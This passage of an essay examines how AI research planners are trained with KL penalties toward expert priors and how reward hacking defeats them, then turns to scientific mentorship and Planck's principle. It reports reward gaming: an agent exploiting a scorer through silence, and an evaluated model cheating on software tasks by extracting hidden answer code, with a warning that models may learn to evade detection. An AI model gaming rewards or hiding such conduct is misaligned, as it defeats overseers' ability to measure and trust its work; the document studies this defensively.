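| Training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of plans that a language model summarised from the papers | 3.4% |
| Rubric rewards with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Rubric rewards without a KL penalty | 29.7% |

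Goel and colleagues looked through the plans and found no obvious gaming in the version without the penalty. That is some evidence against a strong anchor, but the anchor here was a general-purpose model with no special expertise in research. The imitation result is also weak evidence against learning from experts, because the summaries were vague and met only 24.1% of the requirements. In the larger model, the training grader's scores kept rising after about 120 steps while Claude's began to diverge, and later plans gained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

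The requirements come from finished papers, so they reflect some knowledge of what worked. They can also turn one team's solution into a general rule. In an example about improving the instructions that language models read before using software tools, one requirement is that the method decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the instructions, which isn't part of the research goal. A planner with a different but equally good stopping rule could lose a tenth of its score.

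### A sound project that fails and a careless one that succeeds

Suppose a laboratory runs a project with a careful plan and proper controls, and its cell fails. It also runs a project with a short test and no control cell, and that cell passes. An outcome reward gives 0 to the careful project and 1 to the careless one, so training makes careless plans more likely.

Rewarding results can favour careless plans by chance, though this evens out over enough projects. If careful plans succeed 40% of the time and careless ones 25%, then when one of each is tried and only one succeeds, it will be the careless one a third of the time. It would take about fifty projects of each kind for the careful plans to have the better record 95% of the time, and the laboratory, which finishes one project every two years, would need about 200 years to complete them.

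Process ratings immediately score both projects in the pair correctly, provided the experts rate the plans before they see the results. The criteria used by *VersaPRM* (2025), a step-rating model for several subjects, accept a logical step even if it leads in the wrong direction, and a sound project that fails should be treated the same way. But ratings alone leave out what the two projects showed about the materials. If experts keep approving careful polymer projects that keep failing, the model won't learn from the ratings to stop choosing them.

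Whether the team planned well and whether the material works are separate questions. A rating of the research process can answer the first and also determine how much a result should count toward the second. Suppose a material has a 30% chance of working. A careful test and a careless test both pass 90% of the materials that work, but the careful test passes only 5% of those that don't, while the careless one passes half of them. Passing the careful test raises the chance that the material works to 89%, but passing the careless test raises it only to 44%. Failing the careful test lowers it to 4%. A project whose material fails the careful test therefore still deserves credit for its plan, but the material should lose most of its support.

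### Mixing the two signals

Training on both ratings and outcomes can help when their errors differ. In the project behind *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Its overall accuracy was 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with checked answers alone. Using step scores on every problem and checked answers on about 10% of them gave 53.3% and kept the model from exploiting the scores. With the same step scores, accuracy was 48.3% when 1% of problems had checked answers and 50.9% when all of them did. These are single runs, so the ordering may be partly luck, but they suggest that a modest number of checked results can keep a model from exploiting ratings that are easier to obtain.

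The laboratory can't count on a tenth being enough, because its experts' errors are not random. Suppose they rate the liquid electrolyte at 0.7, the polymer at 0.5 and the ceramic at 0.2, while the true success rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If the reward is a weighted average of rating and success rate, the ceramic scores highest only when results get more than about 56% of the weight. At equal weights the liquid still leads, with 0.45 against 0.40 for the other two. Asking more experts wouldn't change this if they all share this doubt about ceramics.

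When expert ratings are part of the reward, a KL penalty toward the expert prior counts the experts' opinion twice. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the ceramic's advantage over the liquid shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13, and the ceramic overtakes the liquid only when β is below 0.05, instead of 0.15. A developer who mixes expert ratings into the reward should therefore weaken the KL penalty, or ask the experts to rate only what they judge well, such as whether the experiment has a proper control, and let the results determine the choice of material.

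## Whether the expert prior protects against gaming of research metrics

Weakening the KL penalty lets results overrule the experts. But developers also count on that penalty to limit metric gaming (reward hacking), which means raising the measured score without raising what the score was meant to measure. The argument for relying on it has four premises:

1. A gamed project looks unlike the work of experienced researchers.
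2. A model that has learned to imitate those researchers therefore gives it a low probability.
3. A KL penalty makes it costly to move toward options with a low probability.
4. That cost outweighs the extra score from gaming, but still lets the model move toward real discoveries.

### A worthless project that scores 10

In the battery example with scores of 0, 1 and 3, the expert prior gave 70% to A, 29% to B and 1% to C, the neglected ceramic. We can add a fourth option, D, a cell design that makes the cycling machine record charge the cell never stored. D is worthless but scores 10, and its prior is 0.0001. The other three are worth exactly what they score. The table gives the best policy at several anchor strengths.

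| β | A | B | C | D | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prior | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 57% | 39% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1.35 | 45% | 39% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 1.62 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 5.2% | 57% | 6.02 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the policy chooses D 57% of the time, even though the experts would choose it once in 10,000 decisions. Doubling β cuts D's share to about 1%, but C, the real discovery, then gets less than 4%, compared with 12% at β = 1 before D existed. Values in between don't help much, because C's share peaks at 6.4%, at β = 1.2, where D still gets more than a fifth of the projects.

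The best policy depends only on each option's prior probability and score. If D were a breakthrough that deserved its 10, its share would be the same at every β. So a penalty strong enough to stop this exploit would also stop any real discovery with the same prior and score.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar limit. It treats a language model as a predictor of observations, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition it. A developer can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but can't condition it on the diamond being there. Likewise, training on a battery score conditions the expert prior on a good test result rather than on a good battery. If the result is astonishing, a flawed test may be a more likely explanation than an astonishing battery.

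### True value rises, then falls

As β shrinks in the table, the average score keeps climbing while the true value goes up and then down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

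Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-n selection, the gold reward followed d(a − bd), where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a similar curve, d(a − b ln d). That curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

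In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and later experiments that reset the reference policy did get more true reward at the same divergence. Still, a fixed penalty mostly controls how far the policy moves from the reference, so it protects the laboratory only if somebody knows roughly how far the policy can move before true reward starts to fall.

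Where the peak falls depends on how good the reward model is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Above that number, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. The battery laboratory's 40 finished projects make only 780 pairs, and those pairs share projects.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true values of the options are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about them from M comparisons. With a divergence of at most K nats, its gain over the starting policy is at most

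σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that an option is relevant to the decision at hand. The 2M is there because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different options. Past the point where K equals the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit on the gain, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

If the laboratory's 40 projects each tested a different option and all were relevant, the logarithm would be ln 41, or 3.7 nats. With 400 projects it would be 6.0 nats. Moving entirely to the ceramic takes 3.0 nats if its prior is 5%, which 40 projects could support, and 13.8 nats if its prior is one in a million, which would take about a million projects. These figures are rough because the model assumes that testing one option reveals nothing about the others. But the general form of the formula fit the results well in experiments by Aouad and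 colleagues, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Noise in a score doesn't by itself make the true value fall as the score rises. Suppose a score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A project that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true value 2 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still predicts a better project. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so the errors in their proxies must have had some other form.

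*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails. A quantity has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so extreme values are rare but not very rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose that among the projects experts would choose, the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and that measurement errors cause the extreme scores. A policy could raise its average score by at least a point by choosing projects with scores above 100 in 1% of cases, up from one in a million. It could also do so by choosing projects with scores above 1,000 in 0.1% of cases, or above 10,000 in 0.01%. The table shows how far each policy diverges from the expert prior, in nats, and includes a light tail for comparison, where the chance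 of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ.

| Scores favoured | New share of projects | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi (order 2), heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 9.2 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence, while the true value stays where it started. The required divergence shrinks toward zero as the errors the policy exploits get larger. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

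Independence is a strong condition. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero for projects of every quality, but only mediocre projects have noisy scores. Selecting the highest scores then picks mediocre projects that got lucky.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They also searched for text strings that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only a few hundredths of a point.

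Research metrics may be worse, because some of them probably have heavy tails. Raw citation and download counts probably do, since a few papers collect far more than the rest. Ratios probably do too when the denominator can come close to zero. For example, a laboratory that estimates a cell's lifetime from the capacity it lost in a two-week test will get an enormous number if measurement error makes that loss look tiny. Speed-ups over a slow baseline have a similar weakness. Benchmark accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the rewards that Tong and Kale's teams built from citations are also bounded, so a policy can game them but can't get unlimited scores. Heavy tails are a problem when errors have heavier tails than true value does, but not when the extreme scores are real.

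The obvious fix is to cap the score. With a cap of 3, D's share at β = 1 falls from 57% to 0.1% and C returns to 12%. But a real breakthrough worth 10 would also count as 3. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its profits were capped. Research value may well be similar, with a few projects mattering far more than the others. Taking the logarithm of the score is a compromise, since it turns the 1/x³ tail into a light one and still ranks a 10 above a 3.

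Another repair is to change the penalty. The last column of the table uses Rényi divergence. Its order-2 form is the logarithm of the average ratio between the policy's probability and the prior's, while KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. Rényi divergence therefore rises as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite where a KL limit can fail to. In its experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with text strings designed to fool the reward model, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did. But the stronger penalty also applies to expert blind spots. If the ceramic's prior is one in a million, a policy that chooses it half the time has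 a divergence of 6.2 nats under KL and 12.4 under order-2 Rényi.

### When the anchor is only an imitation of the experts

These calculations assume that the expert prior exactly matches what experts would do. But an imitation policy is an imperfect copy, and it may give some probability to actions no expert would take.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that imitation makes the divergence of the experts from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence of the policy from the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence of the policy from the experts. For example, if experts never fabricate a result but the imitator does so 1% of the time, a policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the experts is infinite.

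Their main theorem concerns situations that the experts' records don't cover. Under one hypothesis, the experts always behave as they have so far. Under another, they do so until some new event occurs and maximise the score from then on. Both fit the past equally well, so an ideal Bayesian imitator can't rule out the second. It gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its description is, but the extra clause is short. If the clause takes 20 bits to write down, the imitator keeps about a millionth of its belief on the score-maximising version, and a policy that adopts that version outright diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats. This total doesn't grow, however long the policy goes on maximising. More records help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Research produces many of them, such as new instruments, benchmarks and materials.

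Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but it could diverge from its anchor, the original Mixtral, by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing back, and the scoring program gave silence a neutral score of 0.5. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral as teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

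Ten nats correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the imitator probably gave this behaviour a higher probability than its frequency in the training data justified. The agent used most of its allowance early, when it switched to silence, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. With an ordinary fixed penalty, they found that the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all.

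Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of the experts that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. In this invented example, three models fit the laboratory's records about equally well.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid (A) | 70% | 68% | 66% | 68% | 66% |
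| Polymer (B) | 25% | 27% | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Ceramic (C) | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Fabricated result | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 94%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 6% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the experts would, so staying close to the imitator means staying at least as close to the experts.

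Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues also concede that keeping a policy away from radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance. The problem is more immediate for research judgment, because the anchor rules out the ceramic if even one plausible model gives it zero probability. The ceramic can then be tried only if the imitator queries a person who happens to suggest it.

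### Ordinary decisions that add up to gaming

Some gaming also appears in expert work. Researchers sometimes compare a new method with a weak baseline or overstate a result in an abstract, and a model that imitates published papers will learn these habits along with the good ones. The expert prior gives the bad habits a high probability, so the penalty for departing from the prior hardly discourages them.

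In other cases each decision looks normal and only the accumulated effect is strange. If a laboratory makes its endurance test 5% shorter with each project, no single plan looks odd, but after twenty projects the test is little more than a third of its original length. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of diabetes care. A policy rewarded for reducing the cost of insulin learned to give slightly less at each step. Its doses stayed close to those of the base policy, which serves as the expert prior, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

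Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. By this definition, the battery score is an excellent proxy. Its correlation with true value is 0.98 over the experts' choices, because D is almost never among them.

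They recommend penalising differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, the policy's average of (policy probability / base probability) − 1. If r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ score gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

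Choosing a battery project is a single decision, so the occupancy measure reduces to the policy itself. With the penalty weight that the theorem recommends, the best policy gives 89% to C, 11% to D and nothing to the other two. Its average true value is 2.7, whereas no β gets above 0.57 with a KL penalty. This is because D's odds relative to C grow exponentially with its 7-point lead in score under KL. Under the chi-squared penalty, an option's share is proportional to its prior times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, here about 2.35, so D's tiny prior does more to limit its share.

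The recommended weight depends on r, which a laboratory can't calculate without knowing the true values. The penalty also grows very fast for deep blind spots. At the same weight, choosing an option half the time when its prior is one in a million carries a penalty of 50 points.

The table shows the true reward in five test environments, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs with the best weight for that penalty.

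| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous in every setting. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, a KL penalty on actions prevented this but did no better than the unchanged base policy. For language models that write a single answer, penalising occupancy and penalising actions are equivalent, and the small difference in the language-model row is within the variation between runs. Research agents that take many steps are more like the settings in the first four rows.

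Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weights by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues' successor method trains the policy against the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. A lower assumed correlation makes the policy more cautious about relying on the proxy. They chose the correlation by worst-case performance, which doesn't require the true reward, and their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across the environments.

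They also found a practical weakness in the older method, which uses a second network to detect situations the base policy seldom reaches. That network had too little training, so the policy being trained still reached some of those situations. In the language-model test, averaging over an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly.

### A measurement that depends on how one scores cheating

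Gaming has become common enough to disrupt the measurement of AI systems. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

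| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. In this case, a developer who used the time horizon as a reward would give cheating at least twenty-four times as much reward as honest work. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The time horizon is also extrapolated, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours in one row, so it is likely to have heavy tails.

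The evaluation bears on how far anyone can rely on spotting gaming by eye, though it didn't test KL penalties. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. It warned that if later models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

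### What helps beyond the anchor

A second measurement can separate D from C, which no setting of β can do. Suppose the laboratory retests promising cells on a different machine, where D scores 0 instead of 10. Averaging the two scores gives D a 5, and the other directions keep their scores. At β = 1, D's share drops from 57% to 0.9%, and C gets 12%. The second test must have different flaws from the first. Once its score becomes part of the reward, the policy can also learn to exploit any flaws the two tests share, so the laboratory would need to replace tests from time to time or keep some out of training.

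The laboratory can judge when to stop training by tracking outcomes that never enter the reward. For example, it could reward the model for two-week pilots and use the results of full-length projects only to check whether the model's choices are still improving. If 57% of those choices are D, five finished projects will almost certainly include one. Random checks work less well when gaming is rare but earns a very large reward, as with heavy-tailed errors. If one project in 10,000 has a hugely inflated score, a random check of a hundred projects will miss it 99% of the time, but checking the highest scores first will find it immediately.

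Other safeguards each prevent a particular kind of gaming. Neutral rewriting removes the advantage of confident wording, and MONA stops a model from earning reward by making its own later tests easier. Ackermann and colleagues found that penalising sharp gradients also kept models from concentrating on the format of their answers when fixed rules scored those answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict changes in the model's parameters to directions that appeared in runs without hacking. In maths tasks, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. The method requires runs without hacking, so someone must already have recognised the hacking in other runs.

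The battery laboratory must wait two years for held-out outcomes from a full-length project. In that time, a policy can take thousands of training steps and may move most of its choices to something like D. The laboratory can shorten the wait by having another group repeat the highest-scoring pilots before they count toward the reward, which takes two more weeks.

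## Mentors, lineages and Planck's principle

A human researcher also has to learn judgment from very few results. A battery chemist who finishes one project every two years completes about twenty in a forty-year career, or about seven each on the liquid electrolyte, the polymer and the ceramic if they are spread evenly. After seven tries, the chemist's estimate of the polymer's success rate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap between the polymer and the liquid.

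Young scientists therefore start by imitating a mentor for several years, often working on problems the mentor picked. Only later do they choose their own problems and learn from the results. Because universities record who supervised whom, researchers can study which apprentices did best.

### Nobel lineages

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), Harriet Zuckerman studied Nobel laureates who did their prizewinning research in the United States, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living there. Of 92 American winners, 48 had worked as students or assistants under another laureate. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mentored eleven laureates. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* cites a network analysis in which laureates likewise had significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants.

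Zuckerman thought that masters pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn mostly by working together. It includes how to select a problem and frame a question, which is close to research judgment. But masters also pick promising students, and ambitious students seek out promising masters, so the lineages would look much the same if laureates taught nothing and were only good at spotting talent. Zuckerman also found that future laureates accumulated advantages over their careers, so a good first post may explain part of what looks like good training.

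### Do students copy their mentors?

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied an easily counted habit, how many students a mathematician trains. They used records of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. For comparison, they generated 1,000 artificial genealogies that kept each person's graduation year and number of students but reshuffled who had trained whom. If students don't pick up the habit from their mentors, the real genealogy should look like the reshuffled ones.

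Mentors who trained fewer than three students produced students who went on to train 37% more students than expected, so the students weren't simply copying their mentors. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer than expected.

Malmgren and colleagues offer a teaching explanation and a selection explanation for each result. A mentor with two students may give each of them more attention, or may attract students who would have become good mentors anyway. Famous mentors may have less time for students taken on late in their career, or the most ambitious students may look for mentors who are still rising.

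The number of students a scientist trains is also an indirect measure of ability. Scientists with more students tend to publish more and are more likely to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences, but the number also depends on getting an academic post. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) uses a similar measure, and counts anyone who trains no students within 25 years as a dropout, even if they keep publishing.

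### Matching the mentors

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) matched similar mentors instead of randomly assigning equally talented students to them, which would be ideal but could harm students' careers. The data covered 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who were alike on eleven measures, including discipline, citations, publications, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They reasoned that mentors with equal records attract equally good students, so any difference between the students should come from the future prizewinner's hidden skill.

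Before adjusting for other differences, students who graduated before their mentor's prize were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as students of the other mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy. A regression within the matched groups, which also controlled for factors such as the student's citations, reduced the ratios to 2.1 and 1.4. These could be underestimates, because good mentoring may increase a student's citations.

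The two sets of students seem to have been well matched on visible talent. Both got first jobs at similarly ranked universities and later ran groups of similar size. For about ten years after graduation, the students of the future prizewinners were behind, with 28 citations a year against 37. They then overtook the others, so a reward based on the first decade of citations would have favoured the wrong mentors.

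But the matching can't rule out selection on research judgment. A student who can tell which of several equally cited scientists is doing the most important work already has some of that judgment. Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with students who graduated at least ten years before the prize and got nearly the same ratios, but those students could still have recognised good work without knowing a prize would follow. A mentor who has won a prize can also nominate former students for theirs. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes a study in which the number of prizes grew while a small elite won more of them, so prizes may partly reward belonging to the right network.

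### Leaving the mentor's topics

Among students of equally matched mentors, those who worked on different topics from their mentor were more successful, while those who wrote a large share of their papers with the mentor were less successful. Ma and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the size of the second effect. Raising the share of joint papers from 10% to 30% would cut the odds of winning a prize by about a quarter according to their text, but by more than 40% according to their table.

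Cause and effect could also run the other way. A student who writes ten papers with a mentor and then leaves research has a share of 100%, while one who writes the same ten and then 190 more without the mentor has a share of 5%. The second student is far more likely to win a prize, whether or not independence helped. Ma and colleagues controlled for citations and number of coauthors, but not for the number of papers.

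If their interpretation is right, the best students keep the mentor's way of working and give up the mentor's subject. A KL penalty toward a mentor's recorded choices would do nearly the reverse, because it acts on the probability of each research direction. It preserves the mentor's preference for polymers but may not capture how the mentor judges whether a polymer result is worth following up. A student who learned to judge results that way might well choose the ceramic.

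### Planck's claim and the question of age

Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", not because it convinces them. If he was right, scientists are too slow to correct their copied judgment for results to change a field within one generation.

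The easiest part of the claim to test is that older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested it in 1978 using the opinions British scientists expressed about evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, puts the sample at 78 scientists and reports that age had no influence on acceptance. Other accounts say that age was a minor factor, or that those who rejected the theory were about ten years older than those who accepted it.

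These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a quarter of the scientists rejected the theory and ages across the whole group had a standard deviation of 13 years, a ten-year gap in average age between those who accepted it and those who rejected it would explain only about 11% of the variation in acceptance. Age would then have mattered a little but been a poor predictor of a scientist's view.

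Other cases don't follow Planck's pattern closely either. In one study mentioned by Hektoen International, older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. The first French converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists became more likely to convert only after 1785. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. He points out that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within years of its full statement, and that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbooks in about twelve years.

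### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, agree that tests of the effect of age have given little support to Planck's principle. They asked instead whether one eminent person can hold back the ordinary, incremental work of a field. They identified 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used a text-matching program to collect the papers closest in topic to each scientist's recent work, which gave 3,076 narrow subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by elite scientists who were still alive.

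After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. The coauthors had produced only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose by roughly 5%, though that rise could be due to chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

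The extra papers by non-collaborators were disproportionately ones that other scientists went on to cite heavily.

| Rank of the paper by long-run citations | Change in non-collaborators' papers after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the new authors were scientists who had rarely or never published in the subfield before, rather than the star's rivals or a new generation. Many were already established elsewhere. They worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in more recent ideas from outside, and most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the star. Their papers didn't radically disrupt the subfield, according to a measure of how far new work displaces earlier work.

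### What had kept the outsiders away

Few of the 452 stars held positions from which they could block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three sat on NIH grant panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. After the star's death, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in subfields whose star had more citations than the median, compared with 4% in the others.

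The star's colleagues may also have kept outsiders away. Among the more eminent stars, entry rose by 22% in less intellectually coherent subfields, where papers were less alike, and by 7% in more coherent ones. Where several of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, there was no detectable entry. These comparisons are correlational, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

The results support only part of Planck's claim. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain for older stars, although the opponents Planck had in mind were presumably older scientists. The newcomers wrote more in the star's subfield and less elsewhere, without increasing their total output, so losses in other subfields may offset some of the gain. An earlier working-paper version concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".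 The published version draws no policy conclusions, partly because a leader who keeps a young field focused may do some good. It also warns against applying the findings outside the life sciences.

*Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports an apparently contrary result. After a star died suddenly, their collaborators' networks developed much like those of collaborators whose star was still working. But the study measured who works with whom, and a field can change direction while its members keep the same collaborators. It also cites a 5% to 8% fall in collaborators' overall output. That is much smaller than the drop within the star's subfields, so the collaborators may have moved some of their work to other subfields.

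### How far a mentor resembles an anchor

A student who copies a mentor starts with a usable policy instead of spending a career finding one by trial and error. If the student then moves to new topics as results come in, the process resembles training with a KL penalty that weakens over time, though a mentor does several things that the penalty doesn't.

A KL penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the expert prior. But what a student loses by dropping the mentor's topic, which may include a salary, laboratory space and a letter of recommendation, depends on the mentor's generosity. Mentors also influence the reward, because they review papers, award grants and nominate people for prizes, so a student's success is a less independent check on the mentor's judgment than a battery test would be.

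A KL penalty also affects only the policy it is applied to. In the life sciences, an eminent scientist's presence seems to have discouraged outsiders, who had never trained or written with that scientist, from entering the field. Weakening each researcher's attachment to their own mentor would do little to change this, because the outsiders already had different ideas.

### A variety of mentors

The outsiders also show that one anchored model lacks the variety of a field, where different mentors have taught people different things. Suppose twenty laboratories work on batteries. The heads of nineteen have mainstream training and give the liquid electrolyte a 74% chance, the polymer 26% and the ceramic one in a million. The head of the twentieth trained with a ceramics specialist and gives the ceramic 80% and the others 10% each.

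There is then an 80% chance that somebody tries the ceramic in the next round of projects. If all twenty had mainstream training, the chance would be one in 50,000. Lowering β wouldn't help much, because nobody has any results for the ceramic yet.

The field can then change without anyone changing their mind. With the usual success chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the mainstream laboratories succeed 22.6% of the time and the ceramic laboratory 53%. If each laboratory trains new heads in proportion to its successes, and the new heads copy their mentors exactly, the ceramic school's share of laboratories grows from 5% to 11%, 22%, 40% and 61% over four generations. This is Planck's mechanism, and it works like the training loop that imitates only answers that pass a check. It is very slow, but the kind of persuasion Mercier describes would speed it up.

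A developer can put the same variety into a single model by anchoring it to the average of the twenty priors. The ceramic's probability in the average is 4%, so a model that always chooses the ceramic diverges from the average by 3.2 nats, compared with 13.8 from the mainstream prior. At β = 0.05 the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.16, well below the gain in success rate of about 0.36.

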